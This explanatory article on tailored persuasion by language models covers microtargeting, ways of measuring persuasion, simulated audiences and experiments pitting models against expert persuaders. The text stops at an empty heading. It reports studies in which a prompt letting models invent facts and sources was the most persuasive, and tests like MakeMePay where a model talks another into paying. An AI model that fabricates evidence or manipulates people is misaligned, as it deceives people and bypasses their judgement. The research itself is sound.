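# Persuasive arguments written by language models for particular audiences and demographic groups

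## What is a targeted argument?

A targeted argument is tailored to the people who will receive it. The audience may be a broad group such as pensioners, a narrow one such as churchgoing nurses in one county, or a single named voter. Governments target healthy-eating messages, companies target advertisements, and political parties target election leaflets. Until recently, people had to write all of these themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them too.

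Targeted arguments are a form of persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of debates between people and a chatbot, defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. Persuasion can be honest, giving people reasons they can inspect, or it can become manipulation, which deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

Tailoring means changing an argument to fit what its author knows about the recipient, which many papers call "personalisation". Microtargeting means using data about narrow groups or individuals to send them different messages. A party can microtarget with hardly any tailoring. *Online Political Microtargeting*, by Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, gives the example of a farmers' party that saves money by advertising only to people in rural areas, all of whom could see the same advertisement. It also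 describes parties that change the content, promoting family aid to families and student benefits to students. The opposite of a tailored argument is a generic one, whose author had no information about who would read it.

### What an argument can be fitted to

Demographic traits are the simplest information to use when targeting an argument. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave a model up to nine facts about each reader from a list of ten. Seven of the ten were demographic: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religious affiliation, occupation and location. The other three were party, ideology and political engagement. They chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases.

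A person's personality is harder to find out. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Electoral registers don't record these traits, so a campaign has to ask people to fill in a questionnaire or infer the traits from what they do online.

An argument can also appeal to political or moral values. One common scheme, moral foundations theory, sorts moral reasoning into five categories: loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority. Two people might support the same policy, one because it is fair and the other because it protects their country, and a tailored argument starts from whichever reason the reader already accepts.

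Finally, a persuader can respond to what the person has just said. If a householder tells a canvasser that they worry about the cost of a policy, the canvasser can talk about cost without having any prior information about them.

These categories overlap. Religion, for example, is a demographic trait that also suggests what someone values. The choice of trait is still important, and researchers disagree about it. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had tested "simple sociodemographics" when richer psychological characteristics would have served better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cited decades of political science in which party, race, age and gender shape how people vote and which messages reach them, and added that campaigns can obtain data on these traits. Both points can be true, since personality might be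 a better guide to what persuades a person but of little use to a campaign that has no way of learning it.

The University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, an account of Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, describes two readers. One is a 28-year-old woman who is liberal, non-religious and has a college degree. The other is a 61-year-old man who is conservative, religious and finished his education at high school. A campaign that wanted both of them to support action on climate change could tailor its text to each reader.

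Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write one climate appeal for people who care about fairness and another for people who care about loyalty. The fairness version focuses on low-income communities and people of colour, who suffer most from climate change and have the least money and power to protect themselves. It recommends renewable energy and sustainable transport. The loyalty version appeals to love of community and country, describes the threat of rising seas to coastal towns, and recommends sturdier infrastructure. A campaign might well send the fairness version to a young liberal and the loyalty version to an older conservative.

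The two texts give different reasons, but their structure and wording are very similar. Both open with a question beginning "Do you believe in", make an almost identical plea to consider the benefits of climate action, and promise "a brighter and more hopeful future for all". Matching a version to a reader also relies on a guess based on the reader's group. Many 61-year-old conservatives care about fairness, and this one might respond best to an argument about stewardship of creation, which appears in neither text.

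### Message matching before language models

Psychologists were testing this idea well before language models could write the messages. In a 2012 experiment, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen showed 324 people five advertisements for the same mobile phone. All five used the same picture, but the text of each was written for a different Big Five personality trait. The version for extraverts included the line "you'll always be where the excitement is", and the version for neurotic readers included "Stay safe and secure". Participants rated each advertisement and filled in a personality questionnaire. They gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own profile, but the experiment did not test whether they would buy the phone, and people can like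 an advertisement without acting on it.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tried to influence behaviour through three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used "Likes" as a proxy. They worked out which Likes went with which traits from an existing database of Facebook users who had taken a personality test. People who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, for instance, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. They then aimed advertisements at users with those Likes.

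The largest campaign sold beauty products to women, with some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw the version that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but purchases were rare in both groups, at roughly 15 per 100,000 women reached with a matching advertisement and 10 per 100,000 with a mismatched one. Matching did not affect how many women clicked. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching advertisements to people's openness raised installations by a factor of 1.31, and nearly all of the increase came from people low in openness.

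The first two campaigns compared a matched message with a mismatched one. That comparison can overstate the benefit of tailoring, because an advertisement written for extraverts may put introverts off, and a company that does no tailoring would not send them one. Only the third campaign compared a tailored message with the one a company was already using. It was for a puzzle game whose likely players were rather introverted. The standard text advertised "intense action", and the new text read, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installations rose from 0.32% of people reached to 0.37%. The new text might just have been better copy, although Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this does not explain the whole difference.

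Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on US campaigns and said it could predict voters' personalities, made the subject famous. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), seized the firm's computers and reconstructed its methods in a final letter to Parliament. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that this brought the total to up to 87 million people worldwide. Kogan's company sold the data, or predictions derived from it, to Cambridge Analytica, whose staff matched what they bought to records on about 30 million US voters by name, date of birth and location. This gave the firm predicted personality traits and party leanings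 alongside names and addresses, and it could select groups of similar people as audiences for advertising.

It is doubtful that any of this worked. The ICO found that the firm's models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. When a model predicts someone's personality wrongly, a message written for that personality doesn't fit them. The ICO also found that the firm had relied mostly on free, widely used software, though such tools can work well. Staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between what the firm told the public and what it did. The firm claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The regulator suspected that some of Kogan's data had fed into advertising for the 2016 presidential election,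 but could not establish whether any particular campaign had used it. It was investigating data handling and did not test whether the advertisements changed anybody's mind.

### What language models change

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. A user gives it a prompt, which contains instructions and any information it should use, and it writes a reply by estimating which words are most likely to come next. The prompt can include a description of the reader, and changing that description from "28-year-old liberal" to "61-year-old conservative" produces a different text.

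Matz, Teeny and colleagues divide tailored persuasion into two steps: finding out what the recipient is like, and writing a message to suit. Before language models, software already did much of the profiling, with algorithms that estimate personality from Likes, social media posts or credit card spending, but people still had to write the messages. A campaign that wanted fifty versions of a leaflet had to pay somebody to draft them all, so it settled for a few. With a language model, each extra version costs almost nothing, even after tens of thousands. Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that put each participant's survey answers into a prompt and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write that person a message on the spot.

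Campaigns have tried the same thing. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported on a US congressional candidate named Kloiber, who built a letter-writing app with a friend. They used software that in effect googled each voter, then gave the app an anonymised version of the results, and the app wrote each voter a different letter in Kloiber's voice. One recipient, who translated Euripides and ran a book giveaway, was "kind of tickled" that the letter mentioned both.

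A language model can also choose among existing messages instead of writing new ones. For example, it can judge which of a campaign's advertisements suits each person. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) used a language model to score existing political advertisements for how well they fitted a personality. Choosing existing messages is more cautious than writing new ones because a person can approve every word in advance, but the model can do no better than the best message available.

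A language model can write a targeted argument from only a position to defend and a description of the reader. It can also rewrite an existing argument, keeping the main point but changing the examples, the tone or the values it appeals to. The range of possible messages is therefore practically unlimited, and some may go out before anyone has read them.

A model can also argue in conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared single messages, generic and microtargeted, with two kinds of six-turn exchange. In one, the model argued its case directly. In the other, it conducted a "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from counselling, in which it offered no arguments of its own and encouraged people to discuss their own reasons for changing their minds. Campaigns have also started to use conversation. NPR's *Getting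 campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style and exchange texts with thousands of voters at once. In conversation, a model can tailor its case without a data file because people tell it what they think. But the effect of tailoring is hard to isolate, because a chat is also longer than a leaflet and demands more attention, and these differences could explain why it persuades better, if it does.

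### What tailoring could add

The central question is how much more persuasive a tailored argument is than a good generic argument that everyone receives. This is narrower than whether tailored messages persuade people, because a tailored message may change many minds simply by being a good message. In that case, the campaign did not need to collect data about its audience.

Tailoring helps only if different groups respond best to different arguments. Suppose an argument from fairness moves young liberals 6 points on a 100-point scale of support and older conservatives 2 points, while an argument from loyalty does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending either argument to everyone moves people by 4 points on average. Sending each group its better argument moves them by 6, so tailoring adds 2 points. Now suppose the fairness argument moves both groups by 5 points and the loyalty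 argument moves both by 3. Tailoring can't improve on sending everyone the fairness argument. A campaign that sends conservatives the loyalty argument anyway, because it sounds like something they would like, lowers the average to 4 points and does worse than if it had ignored the groups and sent everyone the fairness argument.

Tailoring helps only if groups react differently to the same arguments and the persuader can predict how. Neither is a safe assumption. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages move people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways, which would leave little to gain from tailoring. They also cite work by the political scientist Ben Tappin and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for microtargeting, but only on some issues.

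Evidence conflicts on whether tailoring makes language models more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of how chatbots persuade, cites experiments in which tailored messages beat generic ones and other large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. There is also less research on tailoring than public worry about it would suggest. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most experiments on persuasion by language models have given everyone the same kind of generic message, so they cannot show what tailoring would have added.

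## How do researchers measure whether an argument persuaded anyone?

Researchers can ask people how persuasive an argument is, or they can test whether it changed what people think or do. Asking is quicker and cheaper, and many studies do only that. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers experiments up to October 2025, treats such ratings as a proxy for persuasion, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Stronger studies ask for people's own opinions before and after, add a control group, record behaviour, or return to the same people months later.

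### Ratings of the argument

In the simplest study, people read an argument and rate how persuasive it is, say from 1 to 7. Or they read two arguments and pick the more persuasive one, so they don't have to decide what a "5" means.

People often disagree about which argument is better. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) used crowd workers' pairwise choices to rank 22 debaters. The workers' agreement with one another was only 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The overall ranking was still stable because averaging many choices removes much of the noise. Raters could produce the same low agreement score because different arguments suit different people or because they are clicking carelessly, but a persuader can gain from tailoring arguments to each person only in the first case.

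Campaigns have long used ratings to choose between draft messages, a practice called pretesting. Part of the case for pretesting comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail. Across 40 results, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude toward what it recommended. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe argues that such correlations cannot show which message works better, because they compare people rather than messages.

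Smokers who already plan to quit might find two anti-smoking posters convincing, and many of them might then quit, while committed smokers think both posters are stupid and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if neither poster affected anybody. But a health department choosing between the posters needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating makes more people quit. O'Keefe shows with invented data that ratings can correlate almost perfectly with outcomes across people and still rank the messages in exactly the wrong order.

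In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both rated and actual persuasiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was about zero. Other researchers, including Joseph Cappella, have defended the ratings as valid.

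*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of debates between people and a chatbot, found that people rated the chatbot's replies as most persuasive when they used personal stories, but the tactic most likely to shift people's positions was asking about sources. Ratings could easily overstate the effect of tailored arguments too, because a reader may enjoy a text that mentions their church or home town and rate it highly for that reason.

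### Attitudes before and after

In a before-and-after study, researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, show them an argument, and ask again. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). The models they tested are long out of date, but the study clearly illustrates the method and its problems.

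They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and prepared a claim on each side, making 56 claims. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus on offer for the most persuasive writer. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts:

- make a compelling case to someone who is undecided or opposed
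- act as an expert persuasive writer and use a mix of rhetorical techniques
- use convincing logical reasoning
- make the argument as convincing as possible, inventing facts and sources if that helps.

None of the prompts described a reader, so every argument was generic.

"Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models" reports a study with 3,832 participants. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and the researchers averaged the changes in their ratings. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, scored slightly below the human writers, but the gap was small enough to be chance. The prompt that allowed models to make up facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

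Most readers changed their answer by one point or not at all. Durmus and colleagues point out that people may stay close to an answer they have just given, which would hide some persuasion. People may also guess what the researchers want and report a bigger change than they feel. As a check, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. This check is fairly weak because people who are certain of a fact will repeat it whatever the researchers seem to want. Someone with a vague opinion about space exploration, however, might give a different answer the second time without reading anything.

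The study was also limited because its human writers were not experts in persuasion, the arguments were all in English, and nobody asked the readers for their views again later.

### Control groups

Vague opinions can drift whether or not someone reads an argument, so researchers use a randomised control group. They decide by chance who reads the argument, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the groups. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else. If support rises by 6 points among readers and by 2 points in the control group, the argument's persuasive effect is 4 points.

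Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Josh Goldstein and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article. Among people who had read an article written by GPT-3, an early language model, 43.5% agreed, compared with 24.4% of people who had read no article. Reading the GPT-3 article therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points.

What the control group does also matters. People who have just spent ten minutes talking to a friendly chatbot might answer more agreeably regardless of what it said. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, therefore gave their control group a conversation on an unrelated topic. A control participant might rate the claim that social media make people stupid, discuss whether dogs are better than cats, and then rate the claim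 again. People in the persuasion group can still guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want.

Moore and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions after every message, which shows when they changed their minds. About half barely changed their opinions. The rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then drifted partly back toward their original views.

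Researchers need more groups to test tailoring. Suppose the control group finishes at 50 on a 100-point scale of support, while readers of a generic argument finish at 55, readers of a mismatched argument (one tailored to traits they don't have) at 53, and readers of an argument tailored to them at 56. The tailored argument raised support by 6 points, but the generic argument raised it by 5, so tailoring added only 1. Comparing the tailored argument only with the mismatched one, as two of the Facebook campaigns did, would put the effect of tailoring at 3 points.

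### Behaviour and later follow-ups

People can report a new opinion and never act on it, so many studies ask what they intend to do, such as buy a product or take some advice. But people don't always follow through on their intentions either. A few studies record actual behaviour. Noels and colleagues describe a three-week trial in which researchers counted how many daily mindfulness exercises people started and finished with a chatbot companion. Other studies let people donate real money.

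Recording behaviour is often impractical, but attitudes are a reasonable guide to it when choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This finding only covers comparisons between messages, so a charity could not use it to work out how many extra donations to expect from a 5-point rise in support.

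Nearly all the experiments in the survey by Noels and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the message. Follow-ups are rare, but there are some good ones. Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and found that the reduction in belief persisted after ten days and after two months. Several political experiments found that part of the effect remained after a month or more. The control group has to answer the follow-up as well, since the news may have changed everybody's opinion in the meantime. Some people also drop out, and if they are mostly those who found the argument annoying, its effect will seem to have lasted better than it did.

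### Why tailoring is hard to detect

In the example above, tailoring added 1 point. Detecting a difference that small is very hard, because people's opinions vary for all sorts of reasons and two groups will differ a little by luck. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

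Suppose the standard deviation of people's opinions, σ, is 15 points. Detecting the 5-point difference between the generic argument and no argument takes about 142 people per group. Detecting the 1-point difference between the tailored and generic arguments takes about 3,528 per group, 25 times as many, because the difference is a fifth of the size. If σ were twice as large, both group sizes would quadruple.

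An experiment with 142 people per group would miss a real 1-point gain more than nine times in ten. With so few people, only a difference of about 3.5 points or more counts as statistically significant, so any significant gain the researchers did find would be at least three times the true one. Small studies can therefore lead researchers to conclude that tailoring does nothing, or that it works very well, when its true benefit is modest.

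Researchers need fewer people if they ask for opinions beforehand, because they can then adjust for where each person started. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls from 3,528 to about 1,270. Researchers need more people to find out whether an argument works better on one group than another, such as older conservatives and young liberals. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a single effect of the same size.

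Effects on rare behaviour are even harder to detect. In the Facebook beauty campaign, the purchase rates were 15 and 10 per 100,000. By the same reasoning, an experiment would need about 780,000 women per group to detect that difference reliably, so such experiments usually need an advertising platform.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) ran a more typical experiment in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*. They gave about 1,130 people a fixed text, a generic chat or a personalised chat about climate change and plastic waste. The human participants changed little, and personalising the chat did not significantly change their behaviour. But with about 376 people in each group, and assuming σ is again 15, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect is about 3 points. They could easily have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring.

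### Simulated audiences

Experiments on tailored arguments need thousands of participants, who are expensive to recruit, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. They prompt a model to respond as, for example, a 61-year-old religious conservative, and compare its answers to an opinion question before and after it is given an argument. One computer can simulate thousands of these readers overnight.

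Some evidence supports this. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. It also did this for unpublished studies, whose results it could hardly have memorised.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often predict the direction of an effect correctly but are far less reliable about its size. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two vaccination trials, where the simulated effects largely copied those in the pilot data the researchers had supplied. This is a serious problem for research on tailoring, where the debate is mostly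 about whether the benefit is large, small or zero.

Models are also poor at judging whether an argument changed a particular person's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which people who had posted an opinion confirmed whether a reply had changed it. The models' judgements agreed only slightly with these reports, scoring between 0.079 and 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Durmus and colleagues also had models score the arguments in their study, but the scores did not match the human results well. They suspected that models rate their own writing too highly and agree too readily with what they read.

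Telling the model somebody's demographic traits does not solve this. Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, had models play people who were young or old, male or female, and urban or rural, and compared them with real members of those groups. The task was to judge whether rumours were true after reading arguments on both sides. Some averages matched, with urban and male participants more accurate among both people and models. The match was much weaker on individual rumours, where the correlation with human answers was 0.41 for GPT-3.5, 0.12 for Llama 3 and 0.03 for Qwen 2.5. There were only four people per demographic group, two of whom saw no arguments, and the people read arguments written by a model while the models read arguments written by people. The study is too small, and its conditions for people and models too different, to show how well a model can imitate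 members of a demographic group.

A person's existing opinion may be more useful than their demographic traits for simulating how their opinion will change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested models as participants in social media debates. The models' changes of opinion were statistically indistinguishable from people's only when the researchers gave the models realistic starting opinions.

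Simulated readers also tend to be easier to persuade than real people. Doudkin and colleagues ran their climate experiment on real people and on two simulated audiences, one built from the real participants' details and one invented. After the generic chat, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale among the real people, 5 among their simulated counterparts and 10 among the invented people. The researchers had earlier used 15,000 simulated participants to choose which persuasion strategies to test, so those strategies may be the ones that work best on language models rather than on people.

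Moore and colleagues' system, PersuasionTrace, included a persuader that gave no reasons and just stated on every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated readers moved about 8 points further after talking to this persuader than after talking to GPT-5. One simulated reader rated government censorship of the internet 3 out of 100 and stayed at 3 after talking to GPT-5, but jumped to 92 after the bare assertions. The researchers did not try the assertions on people, but probably few would respond like that.

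They then built a better simulated reader, which keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. Its beliefs changed less in response to the bare assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. A model acting as judge gave its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the ordinary simulation. But the improved version was only marginally more accurate at predicting particular people's beliefs, so a high human-likeness score is weak evidence of accurate predictions. The choice of simulation also changed how the six persuaders ranked. The one that gave no reasons came first or second with the two simpler simulated readers and last with the improved one.

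In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to talk another into handing over money, with no good cause to offer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o got a payment in up to 57% of runs. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used people as the targets in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, and 32.4% of the control group in their trial of AI-literacy training agreed to pay.

The comparison is rough. The control group's 133 people were spread over three tasks, so perhaps 45 of them were given this one, which would put the margin of error at about 14 percentage points either way. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts, which probably made them more generous, but they had also just watched a video about the history of AI, after which their trust in AI fell. Even so, the simulated figure of 57% is well above what the human result suggests, and a safety team that relied on it would probably overestimate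 how easily people give in.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tailoring by having ten models try to persuade simulated clients, each with a detailed profile covering traits such as personality and speaking style. In debates, letting the persuader read the client's profile raised its persuasion score by an average of 18.24%. DeepSeek-V3.2 both played the clients and awarded the scores.

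Han and colleagues checked their method against people. When the judge read real online debates, including the person's final reply, it was very good at identifying which ones had changed the person's mind. But when the simulated client had to write that reply, the resulting scores ranked a successful debate above an unsuccessful one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them held matching ones. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.50.

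The design of the test also accounts for part of the 18% gain. A simulated client is a model following a profile, so a persuader that reads the profile is reading the client's instructions. If the profile describes a practical person who wants quick results, the client will respond to practical arguments because it was prompted to. A real person with the same profile might respond to something else because of a bad memory of a similar policy or a brother who works in the industry.

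## How persuasive are model-written arguments before any tailoring?

Tailoring an argument helps only if the result is more persuasive than a good generic argument, and language models have become very good at writing generic arguments. In 2022, a model could write a short political message about as persuasive as an ordinary person's. By 2026, models that researchers had prompted to supply facts and evidence changed more minds in text conversations than champion debaters did.

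### Single messages

The 2022 result comes from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans with messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. In the first two experiments, some participants read a message by a model, others read one by a layperson, and another group read one that an earlier participant had picked from five the model had written.

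The model's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The laypeople's messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and chance could easily explain the differences between the two groups of messages. Picking from five drafts may have helped a little, since the picked messages were about 0.9 points more persuasive than the others, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment covered four more policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and the model's messages moved people's views by about 3 points.

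In the second experiment, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a person had written it. They rated its author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, but also as less distinctive and less inclined to tell stories.

Bai and colleagues estimated that the model's messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points further than strong Republicans. The human messages showed a similar gap. But the experiments didn't test whether other messages would have moved Republicans further, so they can't show that tailoring would have helped.

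*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points. Given the margin of error, they could be slightly less persuasive than humans or slightly more.

Results varied a lot around this average, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. In the meta-analysis, the model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message together accounted for 82% of those real differences. But with only 12 results, an analysis with that many factors can fit well by accident. The analysis also suggested that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, other factors being equal, which is hard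 to believe. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the finding of parity with humans is an average over old models doing rather different tasks.

Most of the human writers in those studies were not experts. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested GPT-4 against persuasion experts on divisive US issues, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 wrote in the role of a partisan and was about as persuasive as the experts.

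### Conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports by far the largest experiments. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 42,357 people in the UK, who took part 76,977 times in total. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for up to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

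Conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them about 3 points further. With GPT-4.5, a message moved people by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for six-turn exchanges, but their experiments were much smaller.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But differences in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could easily outweigh this. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. They estimated that a model would need more than a hundred times the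 computing power to gain that much from size alone.

The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment produced no detectable gain. Using a reward model worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

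Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points to Meta's openly available Llama models, which had started at 7.3. It made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need access to the biggest models. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

The prompt mattered about as much as the reward model. The researchers wrote eight prompts, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two prompts that took a more psychological approach did worse than the basic instruction. One used deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length,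 and the other used moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to the audience's own moral values. Giving models personal information about participants added only about 0.4 points on average.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start.

Opinions about candidates are harder to shift than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections that randomly assigned participants to talk to a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, which had over 2,300 participants, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale after about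 six minutes. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

The models also changed preferences in Canada and Poland. They had little effect on Americans who already supported the candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the size of the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

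### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more persuasive than skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants were not told whether they were typing to a human or a model. The first three of the four experiments used ten UK policy positions. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were given the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

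To encourage effort, the researchers offered £1,000 to the best performer in each of three human groups. The 87 laypeople came through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 competitors. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically had about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

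| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models were more persuasive than every group of humans. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

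Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and look up what the model would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, a change that could be due to chance, and they still trailed the models in the second experiment by 4.1 points. The best debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 points below the models' average.

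An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers then limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This suggests that some of the humans' disadvantage came from the rules of the contest. Participants couldn't paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner can paste in text a colleague has already written. The canvassers may also have been less persuasive because they weren't talking to people in person.

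In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They had first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what individual donations achieve, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that the models' advantage extends to behaviour, although people may be much more careful with larger sums than with a £1 bonus they have just been given.

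### Do more facts explain it?

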